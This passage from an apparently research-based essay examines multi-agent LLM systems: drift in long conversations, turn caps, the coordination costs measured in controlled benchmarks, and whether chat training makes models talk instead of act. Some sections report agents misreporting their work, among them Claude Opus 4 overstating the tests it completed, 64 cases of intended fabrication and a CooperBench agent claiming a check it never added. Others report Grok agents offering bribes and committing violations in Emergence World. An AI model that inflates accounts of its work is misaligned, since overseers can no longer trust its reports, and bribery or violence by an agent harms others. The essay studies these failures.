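*Stay Focused* (2025) partly avoids this difficulty by counting the debates whose results deteriorate as they go on. It finds this drift in 6.6% of debates on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and in 8.4% on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems. Drift was far more common on writing tasks, at 74.6% for news summaries and 88.6% for a paraphrasing task. It occurred whether agents decided by consensus or by vote. Scoring may partly explain the gap between tasks, since each rewrite of a summary can lower its score a little, while the score of a multiple-choice answer changes only when the agents change their answer.

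Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, set a limit of 10,000 iterations to find out which pairs of agents would keep talking. In each pair, a Designer gave suggestions and a Programmer answered only with C code. Their task was to write a mathematical game based on the Fibonacci numbers. Basu and colleagues tried 12 pairings of seven open models and ran each pairing twice, with similar results.

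Only DeepSeek-R1 paired with itself had a correct program at the first iteration and kept to it until the last. In *What are you talking about*, a summary of the study, co-author Miroslaw Staron names three other pairings that began with a correct program but moved on to other topics, such as related number theory, and never came back. Some Programmers copied the Designer's messages. The study measured how well the two agents kept to their roles by the overlap between their messages, so copying produced high scores and looked like close cooperation.

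The role prompts in this experiment did not say when to stop, and the researchers chose a game because agents could keep modifying it without leaving the subject. If the software had saved the first program that compiled and ran correctly and then ended the conversation, at least four of the 12 pairings would have succeeded almost immediately. Further talk was unnecessary for those four, and three of them ended up worse off.

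The drift may also have a technical cause. Basu and colleagues set a limit of 4,096 tokens, which holds only about 40 messages of 100 tokens each, although they describe it as enough to retain the full message history. If the limit applied to the models' input, the original task could have dropped out during a longer conversation, and the agents would have drifted because they could no longer see what they were supposed to write. The experiment is a good reason to avoid leaving such pairs unattended, but it cannot show how often current agents would drift, because it used only one task and models that were small or at least a year old by 2026.

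### Turn caps, termination checks and silence

A turn cap works no matter what the agents write, so it is a good safeguard against conversations that would otherwise never end. Ratliff's prepaid credit acted as a spending cap and stopped the agents when his requests had not, although running out of credit would also have stopped any useful work.

It is hard to choose a cap in advance. In Becker's experiments, two turns would have been enough for many discussions, but that cap would have cut short the strategic questions that benefited from more turns. A cap on one conversation also doesn't prevent the next one. HurumoAI's agents could hold meetings back to back, and only the cost and Ratliff's patience limited how many compliments they produced.

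A termination check can adapt to the conversation. In the simplest kind, used in CAMEL, an agent announces that the task is complete, so the check is only as reliable as that agent's judgement. Becker describes an alternative from a negotiation game, where a separate classifier judged whether a discussion was still going, was complete or was unlikely to reach agreement. Ending a conversation once the agents agree saves money, but they can agree on something false, as the Village's agents did about o3's contact list. If the agents are writing code, running it is a better check than asking them whether they are satisfied.

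Staron recommends monitoring conversations for repetition and drift as they happen, because agents that have drifted for a long time are unlikely to recover. A repetition check would easily catch endless goodbyes or a Programmer copying its Designer. It might have missed much of the offsite discussion, because each message added some small new detail, such as difficulty ratings or parking. Catching that would require checking whether the agents had done anything since the last plan, and the missing spreadsheet would have been a clue.

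Letting agents stay silent can lower *R* directly. *My Agent Replies to Everything*, a software vendor's troubleshooting page, attributes over-replying to instructions that tell an agent to be helpful without saying when to keep quiet. It recommends explicit rules for when to respond, and at most one response at a time. This is practical advice from a company supporting its own product, so it's weak evidence that the rules work, but simple arithmetic supports them. If agents reply only to messages that name them, *R* cannot exceed the average number of agents named per message, however many are in the channel. If half the messages name one agent and the rest name nobody, *R* is at most 0.5, and a conversation averages at most two messages, including the opening remark.

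If the model rather than the software applies the rule, it has to read the conversation first. In a channel of five agents, if the other four read the whole conversation after each of 150 messages of 100 tokens, they would use about 4.5 million input tokens, even when most of them decided to say nothing. The model may also decide badly, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did when it resumed its monitoring updates in the Village. A software filter that starts an agent only when a message names it avoids both problems, although agents that constantly name each other, as HurumoAI's sometimes did, could still keep a conversation going.

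Such a filter would also silence an agent that has noticed a mistake if nobody has asked it anything. That seems a minor drawback for a social channel like Ratliff's, and a spending limit can stop any chatter that gets through the filter. If agents are supposed to find errors in each other's work, it would probably be better to let every agent speak and give each a fixed number of turns.

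## What do controlled comparisons show about the cost and value of discussion?

The agents at HurumoAI and in the AI Village spent turns and money on discussion, but nobody tested the same agents on the same work without it. Several research teams have come closer to such a test, using tasks with a definite score.

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison, testing five designs with the same prompts and tools. The first was a single agent working alone. In the independent design, several agents worked in parallel without communicating, and the software joined their outputs at the end. In the centralized design, a manager agent delegated the work and combined the results. In the decentralized design, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. The hybrid design had a manager and also let the workers message each other.

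The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in these five designs on six benchmarks. The most capable were 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results cover 260 of the 270 possible combinations because Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it could be run on two of the benchmarks. The independent groups make it possible to separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them talk.

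### How many turns does coordination use?

A lone agent took 7.2 turns per task on average. Independent groups took 11.4, decentralized groups 26.1, centralized groups 27.7 and hybrid groups 44.3. Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the extra turns divided by the lone agent's turns. The overhead was 58% for independent groups, 263% for decentralized groups, 285% for centralized groups and 515% for hybrid groups.

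The extra turns brought little benefit on average. Lone agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, compared with 47.7% for decentralized groups, 46.3% for centralized groups and 45.2% for hybrids. Independent groups did worst, at 37.0%. This agrees with Tekofsky's informal impression that one agent did about as well alone as the whole Village.

It is less clear whether the messages took anything away from the work. Kim and colleagues say that all the designs had the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. They also report that lone agents achieved 2.8 times as many successes per token as decentralized groups, although the two succeeded about equally often. These statements can both be true only if the groups used tokens beyond the matched budget. Messages displace task actions if they come out of a fixed budget, but otherwise they just increase the group's total token use.

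Larger groups need disproportionately more turns. Kim and colleagues fit the total number of turns *T* for *n* agents as

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but it is rough because it averages over very different designs. With three agents, the independent groups used 11.4 turns and the decentralized groups 26.1, so how agents communicate can matter as much as how many there are.

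The best group size also depends on the model and the metric. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest in groups of seven, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size in the decentralized design. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* found an optimum of about eight agents for tokens per agent, not application quality.

### Were the groups better off talking?

The table shows how much higher or lower each kind of group scored than a lone agent, as a percentage of the lone agent's score. The figures are Kim and colleagues' averages across models.

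| Task | Lone agent | Independent (no messages) | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On all five tasks, the groups that talked did better than the groups that didn't. Groups that talked usually did no better than a lone agent, but discussion made up for some of what they lost by dividing the work.

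Most of the gain on financial analysis came from agents working in parallel. Groups whose agents exchanged no messages scored about 55%, roughly 20 percentage points more than a single agent. Adding a manager raised the score by another 8 points, to 63.1%.

The Minecraft results look most like crowding out. Kim and colleagues argue that messages used up tokens the agents needed for reasoning. But the independent groups, whose agents sent no messages, lost the most, and the hybrid groups, which used the most turns, lost the least (39.1%). Splitting up the task therefore probably did more damage than the messages. Joining the outputs without checking them may also work particularly badly for a sequence of crafting steps, which would make the independent groups' losses larger than necessary.

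The sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, is an exception. Independent groups scored 1.7% above a lone agent, and centralized groups scored 19.2% below. Each model attempted only 20 tasks in each design, so the individual scores are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The result still fits the idea that a manager isn't worth adding when there is little to manage, since these agents had only two tools.

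Messages helped mainly by exposing mistakes. In designs where agents checked each other's work, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% compared with a lone agent, and by 31.4% on financial analysis, where answers are structured numbers and easier to verify. Errors rose by 4.6% in the independent groups. Kim and colleagues found coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralized groups and 12.4% in hybrids, so more channels did not mean better checking.

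### When one agent is already good enough

If a lone agent solves most of its tasks, a group has few errors left to correct but still has to pay for coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a lone agent's success rate passes about 45%. The estimate comes from two terms in a regression, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*.

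Here *P* is the lone agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is positive only when *P* is below 0.17 (0.040 / 0.236), which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%.

The threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That range alone would allow thresholds from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The −0.236 is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

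The threshold has done better as a rule of thumb. It correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, all of them software or command-line tasks. On the office tasks, however, lone agents scored 62.9%, well above the threshold, and decentralized groups still did slightly better. The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and explicitly not a universal principle.

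If the rule holds for newer models, groups will lose their advantage on any fixed set of tasks as lone agents improve. Groups could still help on harder tasks, where lone agents fail more often.

### Two programmers with separate copies

The independent groups in that study did not communicate, but the study also combined their outputs differently from those of the other groups. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of messages more directly by comparing pairs of agents with and without a messaging tool.

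Their benchmark has 652 programming tasks. Each agent in a pair receives a description of one feature to add to the same codebase, but cannot see its partner's description. In one example, one agent has to make images changeable while they are being saved, and the other has to add a backup function. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. At the end, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair fails if the changes conflict or either set of tests fails.

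Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that had to build both features. Across all five models, the pairs' success rate was 30% lower on average. Part of this gap comes from keeping the two agents apart, so it does not measure the harm done by talk. The lone agent could read both descriptions and all of its own code, while the pair had to reconstruct that knowledge through messages.

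Letting agents send messages made no statistically significant difference to their success, although they spent as much as 20% of their steps on them. Plans, questions and status updates each made up about a third of the messages. Agents that spend 20% of their steps on messages have to achieve 1.25 times as much with each remaining step to break even.

The messages probably did not crowd out action, because the agents were not short of steps. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit. If extra steps would not have helped, the steps spent on messages displaced little useful work. The messages still cost money, and repetitive ones may have distracted the agents by filling up their prompts.

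### What the messages did achieve

In four of the five models, messages significantly reduced merge conflicts. An early plan was the best predictor of avoiding them. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for pairs that did not. The agents chose whether to plan, so easier tasks could explain some of the difference, but Khatua and colleagues found a significant reduction in seven of eight difficulty levels. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names, and asked fewer questions relative to the number of plans they sent.

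Agents can avoid merge conflicts and still fail the tests. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Their changes merged cleanly, but the software didn't work.

Other pairs discussed the right things but did not act on what they had said or heard. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not see that agent's copy of the code, so it could not verify the claim. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to agents ignoring what a partner had clearly told them and 32% to broken or uncheckable commitments. They attributed only 26% to the communication itself, such as an agent leaving a direct question unanswered.

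Changing the amount of discussion would not have fixed most of these failures. An agent gives its partner something to check when it pastes in the code it has written, but not when it sends another message saying that the work is complete.

On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each new agent brings another feature that has to work. If the features succeeded independently, a 68.6% success rate for two would imply √0.686, or 82.8%, for each one. Three would then all succeed 56.8% of the time, and four 47.1%. The actual rates were lower, so the larger groups seem to have had trouble coordinating, though this seems to explain only part of the drop.

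### How common are repetition and missed endings?

Researchers have also read the logs of failed groups and labelled what went wrong. Mert Cemri and colleagues published a frequently cited set of labels, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in 2025. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three families, which cover system specification, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. Labelling requires judgement, but their annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

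In the revised figures from late 2025, repeated steps made up 15.7% of the labelled failures, actions that did not match the agent's own reasoning made up 13.2%, and failures to recognize when to stop made up 12.4%. Together, these three types account for about two fifths of the total.

One would expect talk that replaces action to fall into these categories, but they also include many other failures. An agent that runs the same failing command ten times is repeating a step without discussing anything. An agent can miss the end of a task by continuing to edit a program that already works. An agent that correctly decides to fix one file and then changes another would fall into the reasoning category. The percentages are shares of failures, so one can't tell from them what share of its turns a group wasted, or whether a lone agent would have wasted fewer.

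The figures may not carry over to other kinds of groups either. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a workspace and a common controlling process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, and argues that repeated steps in MAST's sense do not arise among them. Separated agents can evidently still send repetitive messages, though. In CooperBench, where the agents worked in separate containers, a language-model judge identified repetitive status messages in 14.7% of the failures.

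### A pipeline that planned and wrote no code

Jeremy McEntire, head of engineering at the holiday rental company Wander, says in *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace* that he gave four agent designs identical software tasks and budgets. He reports that a lone agent completed all 28 tasks. A pipeline, in which specialized agents handled successive stages with reviews in between, completed none and spent its entire $50 budget on planning.

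McEntire describes the experiment differently in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*. In that account, every design had the same single task of building an application's backend from seven small services. The pipeline scored 0/28, spent $1.90 over five planning stages and never wrote any code. McEntire corrected the interviewer, who had repeated the claim about the $50.

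The interview is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and the correction makes his result less impressive. He does not define the 28 there, but he mentions a scoring rubric fixed in advance, so 28 is most likely the number of points on it. Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News reports that a group with a manager completed 64% of 28 programming tasks, and that agents coordinating through a shared environment completed 32%. Those percentages match scores of 18 and 9 out of 28. If these are all scores on one project, the lone agent succeeded at a single project rather than at 28 separate tasks.

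Neither McEntire's article nor the interview gives the number of times he ran each design. It is safest to assume one run per design, which leaves a lot of room for luck. The group with a manager apparently scored ten points lower than the lone agent, yet McEntire says that its manager declined to delegate, so one agent presumably did most of the work in that group too. Messages between agents can hardly explain the gap if the manager gave the others little to do, so some of it may be luck.

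Some of these details probably come from a different run. The article says that the agents rejected 87% of submissions, and the interview describes four rejected code reviews and nine verification stages that each passed "zero out of zero" tests. But the pipeline stopped before writing any code, so there was none to review. McEntire mentions two earlier studies, and the reviews may come from the one that also used a pipeline to build a backend.

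If the failed run is taken at face value, planning prevented the work by blocking the next stage, not by using up the budget. The pipeline had a series of gates, and the agents that were supposed to write the code apparently had to wait for a plan that never became final. The pipeline still had $48.10 left, so neither a larger budget nor cheaper messages would have helped.

In the record of his preprint, *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026), McEntire also claims that coordination takes 25.5% of tokens with three agents and 69.4% with fifteen, regardless of the model's capability. He reports the variation between models as 0.0000. Measurements of real agents would almost certainly vary a little, so this figure looks like a consequence of the formula he used. Kim and colleagues also found that overhead grows with group size, but they measured it from execution logs.

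He is an independent researcher whose theory predicted these failures, and he builds open-source tools meant to prevent them. One of the tools, Pact, replaces agents' opinions of each other's code with automatic tests. Using tests this way may well be a good idea, and the nine empty verification stages would be a reason to do it. But his experiment is more useful as an illustration of how a pipeline can get stuck than as evidence of how often that happens.

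### When is discussion worth its cost?

Discussion is more likely to be worth the tokens it uses when agents can use what they hear to choose different work. Anthropic's security researchers compared a group of agents that coordinated their search for software vulnerabilities with agents that each searched a preassigned part of the code. The two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability found in the core directories. The coordinating agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaws. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up under both methods.

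The resources spent on coordination were not wasted, because the coordinating agents found vulnerabilities that the independent agents missed. The independent agents also found some that the coordinating agents missed, and some of the difference must come from confining the independent agents to their assigned areas. Mistakes were also less damaging in this task than in CooperBench. An agent that overlooked a flaw did not spoil the others' work, whereas a wrong assumption in CooperBench could ruin both features.

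Agents talked far more in the Virtual Lab, a scientific research system that Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. One agent played a principal investigator and held meetings with specialist agents and a critic. They designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against newer variants of the coronavirus. Human researchers made and tested 92 of the designs, and two showed promising binding to recent variants.

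The Virtual Lab is good evidence that long discussions and useful work can go together, but weaker evidence that the discussions were the reason for the results. A human set the agendas, established protein-modelling programs did much of the technical work, and laboratory tests showed which designs were good. To measure what the meetings added, one would have to compare the results with those of a single agent given the same model, tools and human help.

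Unlike HurumoAI's offsite, the meetings had a purpose outside the conversation, because they had to produce a workflow that people could run. Similarly, the agents in Kim and colleagues' financial groups had separate findings that a manager could compare and combine. In both cases, an agent could contribute something the others lacked or catch an error they had missed.

When one agent can handle the whole job, as the stronger models could in about half of CooperBench's tasks, giving it to that agent avoids the overhead of coordination. If the job has to be split, the agents should exchange plans with file names and line numbers before they start, and agree on how the parts will behave together. After that, the most useful messages contain something the other agent can check.

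## Does training for chat make models talk instead of act?

Before language models are used as agents, they learn to predict text and later go through chat training. In chat training, people compare replies to the same message, and the developer trains the model to write the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge only the reply, so a clear plan for a fundraiser looks helpful whether or not anyone raises money. Models trained on these ratings might learn to treat a good plan as a finished job. A group of them could then keep talking even when nothing prevents them from acting.

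### How a preference between replies could become a habit

In the standard method, the developer first fits a reward model, which gives each reply *x* a score *r*(*x*). The fit looks for scores that match the raters' choices, on the assumption that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

This method is known to favor long replies, because raters have often preferred the longer of two. Suppose, for illustration, that raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. The longer reply would score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the model to get high scores, and the longer reply scores higher every time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time. A mild preference among raters, whether for long replies or agreeable ones, can therefore become a strong tendency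 in the model. Developers can limit the effect by correcting scores for length, or by penalizing the model for drifting too far from how it wrote before this training.

In a chat window, a habit of writing plans does little harm, because the model often can't do anything except write, and the person who asked for the plan carries it out. In an agent group, the reader is another model with the same kind of training. It may answer a plan with praise or with a plan of its own, as HurumoAI's agents did when they spent their meetings complimenting each other. If it also treats every message as a request for help, conversations take longer to end.

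If this explanation is right, a model should talk more after preference training than before it, and most of the extra text should be in messages that somebody reads. However, developers now also train models on tasks such as programming, where software checks the result and a plan without code gets no reward, which should weaken the habit. The strength of the habit in a current model would then depend on the mix of the two kinds of training, which developers rarely publish.

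### Does preference training still make conversations longer?

*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to hold conversations. The trained agents are tested on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two agents with private goals spend up to 20 turns negotiating or making plans. Another language model scores how well the trained agent reached its goal. In the main comparison, the agent's partner is the original Qwen3.5-4B.

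One version of the model was trained first on example dialogues and then on preferences between segments of dialogue. It wrote an average of 436 tokens per conversation, compared with 300 for the original model, and its conversations lasted 14.4 turns instead of 13.1. Its relationship with its partner also scored higher, at 1.49 compared with −0.19. Longer and friendlier conversations would be expected if preference training teaches models to talk.

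The extra words may have helped, since the goal score also rose from 4.33 to 5.28 out of 10. On the 70 hardest settings, however, the preference-trained model used 24% more tokens than the original, despite slightly shorter conversations, and scored only slightly higher (3.54 compared with 3.46).

Learning from examples, the first stage of training, probably didn't make the model wordier. A version that only imitated a larger model's dialogues used about as many tokens as the original and finished in 11 turns. But the two versions learned from different examples, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the preferences. The preferences were also between stretches of dialogue, whereas ordinary chat training usually compares single replies. Because the only thing to do in SOTOPIA is talk, the result can't show whether a wordier model would do less of some other job.

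### Thinking instead of acting

A lone agent can also plan instead of acting. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) had 19 models from 2024 and early 2025 repair real software bugs, each working alone in the same scaffold. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the log of each run, without telling it whether the repair had worked, and had it score from 0 to 10 how far the agent had relied on its own reasoning instead of interacting with its environment. Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

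Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 3.5 on this scale, while other models averaged 2.2. (The study's introduction gives the difference as nearly threefold, but these averages make it about 1.6 times.) Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. Each additional point on the scale went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others.

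Some of that correlation may reflect ability, because the smallest models had the highest scores and would be expected to fix fewer bugs anyway. A comparison within one model avoids this problem. OpenAI's o1, set to low reasoning effort, fixed 21.0% of the bugs. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each bug and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%. The score therefore helps identify attempts that are going badly, but this result doesn't establish that overthinking is the cause. An agent that is already stuck may start planning because it has run out of things to try.

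The overthinking score also covers more than planning. An agent gets a high score if it writes increasingly elaborate plans and carries out little of them, which Cuadron and colleagues call analysis paralysis. But it also gets a high score if it takes several actions at once without waiting for the results, or if it gives up because it has predicted that the task will fail. Only analysis paralysis resembles crowding out. The score also doesn't simply measure how much an agent writes, since o1 set to high effort used more reasoning tokens but had a slightly lower average score (2.43 compared with 2.77).

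These results are hard to attribute to chat training. A reasoning model's deliberations are not addressed to anyone, and o1's users don't see them, so raters' preference for long replies is an unlikely cause. Training models to reason at length is a more plausible cause, but that explanation doesn't fit every model, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which is not one.

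The largest change came from letting o1 use its built-in format for tool calls instead of writing commands as ordinary text. Its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. If both configurations used the same version of o1, chat training cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both. The tool-call format may not explain all of the difference either, because it raised o1's score on a separate test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

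Cuadron and colleagues deliberately used a single agent, so no other agent could read its plans or reply to them. In a group, an agent might post a plan that it would otherwise have kept in its reasoning, and the others might then discuss it. But another agent waiting for the result might also prompt it to act. The study gives no evidence about which is more likely.

### When agents do not do what they say

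Chat training could also reward a model for sounding as if it has done the work, since raters often can't check. In the Village, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Tekofsky writes that Claude agents tend to exaggerate their achievements. AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of intentional deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so.

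Village agents therefore seem to have written most of the false reports without stating any plan to deceive. A habit of writing what readers would like to hear could explain this. But the agents also lose information when they condense their memories, and an agent that has forgotten which tests it ran could easily write an inflated report without any such habit.

Agents can also promise something and not follow through. In Emergence World, a simulated town described below, agents running on Grok made roughly 25 explicit offers to trade favours for votes and five offers of bribes. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) checked these offers against the records of votes and payments. Across all the towns in the study, the records confirmed only two traded votes and no completed bribes. In some cases the promised payment never arrived, and in others the recipient voted the other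 way or returned the money, so the agents who made the offers were not always the ones who failed to act. An abandoned bribe is also hard to count as a failure to get on with the task.

### Different models in the same village

A better way to look for an effect of training is to compare different models in the same setting. The Village roughly does this, because its agents share a chat and a goal. GPT-5, like o3, neglected its goals to work on spreadsheets, "for weeks on end" according to Tekofsky, whereas GPT-5.2 had not done so by the end of 2025.

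However, OpenAI did not release GPT-5.2 until December 2025, so it had been in the Village for a few weeks at most and had not had time to neglect its goals for weeks on end. It also had different goals from those o3 started with in the spring, and a much shorter memory file. An agent whose memory is full of notes about its trackers has a reason to open them again the next day that a newcomer lacks.

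Chat training also doesn't explain the spreadsheets well. A model that had learned to please readers would probably write long messages to the other agents rather than spreadsheets that nobody opens. GPT-4.1 fits the explanation better, since it wrote the longest messages in the Village and is not a reasoning model. But o3 is a reasoning model, which OpenAI had trained extensively on problems with checkable answers, and it still drifted away from its goals. Either that training did not carry over to fundraising and event planning, or the spreadsheets have some other cause.

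The other companies' models had different weaknesses. Tekofsky found that Gemini agents tended to assume their computers were broken, while Claude agents exaggerated. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train their models for chat, so chat training alone cannot explain why their agents went wrong in different ways. It could explain a shared weakness, such as how readily they believed in o3's contact list. Differences between the companies' chat training could also matter, but one would need to know what they are.

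Improvements between models are just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches in the Village's tournament, compared with 8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, compared with 8. Tekofsky credits the faster pace to more reliable and effective actions. A model that misclicks less gets more done per hour even if it talks just as much.

### Did the GPT agents in Emergence World talk themselves to death?

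Emergence World comes closer to a controlled comparison. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. The roles, rules, tools and starting resources were the same in all five.

The agents have to work to stay alive. They lose energy constantly and die when they run out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents present their recent achievements at regular meetings, where the others vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also pass laws at a town hall if 70% of them agree.

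| Town | Alive at the end | Public posts | New articles in the constitution | Buildings that at least 3 agents visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 249 | 32 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 281 | 12 | 94% |
| Mixed | 3 | 360 | 15 | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 18 | 0 | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 12 | 0 | 24% |

Emergence AI, the developer, reports in its post *Emergence World* that the GPT agents "failed to take actions related to survival" and were all dead within seven days. In Fortune, Angelo (2026) writes in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that the agents forgot to prioritize their own survival. Neither mentions long discussions. The paper by Akkil and colleagues says that the GPT agents "act but do not coordinate". A Romanian news report, Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc*, says the agents discussed cooperation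 at length but never did much. That would be a striking case of talk replacing action, but neither the paper nor Emergence AI's post supports it.

The figures suggest that the GPT agents did too little of everything, including talking in public. Proposals came up for a vote and nobody voted. The ten agents formed almost no declared relationships with each other. They published 12 posts in seven days, or about 1.7 a day, while the Claude agents published about 16.6 a day over the whole run. Daily rates matter here because dead agents can't post. The Grok agents' town lasted four days, but they still published 4.5 posts a day.

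These counts leave out private conversations, so the GPT agents may have talked a lot in private. Agents could message each other directly or speak to anyone nearby, and Akkil and colleagues do not report how often the GPT agents did so. The company has released the logs, so someone could check by comparing the number of messages about energy and credits with the number of attempts to recharge.

Agents survived in the towns where they wrote the most. This doesn't mean that writing kept them alive, but some communication clearly helps in this world, because an agent that never presents its work can't count on a grant, and no agent gets one unless others vote. Presenting and voting are therefore task actions as much as coordination, and the GPT agents' silence was part of the problem.

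The Claude town is the better place to look for crowding out. Its agents passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, and went on to cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. They voted in favour 98% of the time. The legislation gave the town one new tool, which the agents used six times. But all ten agents survived and none committed a crime, so any work the lawmaking displaced wasn't essential.

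Agents given the same instructions against excessive talk behaved differently. Every agent's prompt said "Prioritise *acting* over *organising*" and warned that empty talk uses up energy. The Claude agents still wrote a long constitution, while the GPT agents neither acted nor organised. Every town ran with these instructions, so nobody knows how much more the agents would have talked without them.

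### What a difference between models can show

Akkil and colleagues changed only the model, so any differences between the single-model towns that aren't due to chance presumably come from the models. The paper gives detailed figures for one run per town, but the team ran each set-up several times and saw the same general outcome each time. A model's behaviour depends on its training, so training seems to matter in that broad sense.

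This is far from showing that chat training is the cause. These models also differ in size, the text they learned from, how much practice they had with tools and how much they reason before acting. The Grok agents ran with reasoning switched off. All four were cheaper models that the team chose to save money, and GPT-5-mini may have been too weak to keep track of more than 120 tools. Its agents collectively adopted only about a fifth of them, while the Claude agents adopted nearly three quarters.

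A model's behaviour can also depend on the other agents around it. In a town of only Grok agents, 4.6% of their actions were violations such as theft or assault, compared with 0.4% in the mixed town. The Claude agents, by contrast, committed violations only in the mixed town, after another agent had repeatedly burned down buildings, including one agent's home. Nobody reported a similar comparison for talk, but if the violation rate can change tenfold depending on which other agents are present, a model might also send more messages when the agents around it are talkative.

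Isolating an effect of chat training requires two versions of the same model that differ only in that training. Neither the Village nor Emergence World has such a pair. Gong and colleagues' preference-trained Qwen is the closest example, and it did become wordier.

### Training models to say less

If training made models talkative, different training should be able to make them less so. Gong and colleagues designed a method called TACT to do this. A small model holds a conversation, and a larger one, Qwen3.5-27B, suggests two alternatives to each of the small model's messages. The first is shorter but keeps the meaning, while the second may change the substance, for example by accepting the partner's condition or ending the conversation.

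The method then generates one reply from the partner to each suggested version of the message. It estimates how much the exchange has helped using *I*, the increase in the average log-probability that the small model assigns to the text of its own goal. Of the versions that pass some basic checks, the method selects the one with the highest *I* / *C*, where *C* is the length of the message in tokens. A version with *I* = 0.3 and 30 tokens (0.010 per token) would beat one with *I* = 0.4 and 50 tokens (0.008). The larger model is then shown the selected version and gives feedback on the small model's original message, token by token.

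On SOTOPIA, this raised the goal score from 4.33 to 5.61, the highest of any method in the comparison. The model's token use per conversation fell from 300 to 281, while the number of turns rose from 13.1 to 14.2.

The selection rule may be the reason, because it penalizes the number of words in a message but not the number of messages. When Gong and colleagues trained only on the shorter rewordings, the model used even fewer tokens (250) and even more turns (14.6). The extra turns are a drawback in a group of agents. Shorter messages take less processing to read, but each one can still trigger a reply from everyone in the channel.

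Some simpler training did shorten the exchanges. In one version, the larger model scored the small model's messages but made no suggestions, and it was instructed to favour progress and brevity. Conversations fell to 10.6 turns, with a goal score of 5.15 and 275 tokens. Without those instructions, the results were similar, at 11.1 turns and a score of 4.96. Most of the reduction in turns therefore seems to come from learning from a more capable model rather than from the instruction to favour brevity.

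On a second benchmark, AgentSense, TACT also reduced messages per conversation, from 14.3 to 12.5, while the success rate rose from 48.4% to 54.2%. Learning from the larger model without suggestions or special instructions led to a similar success rate (54.6%), with 13.3 messages per conversation.

A prompt asking the original model to be concise cut the messages much further, to 9.9, though the success rate fell to 45.2%. So even if training caused the habit, a developer can suppress much of it without retraining. On SOTOPIA, the same kind of prompt left the number of turns unchanged, so its effect evidently depends on the situation.

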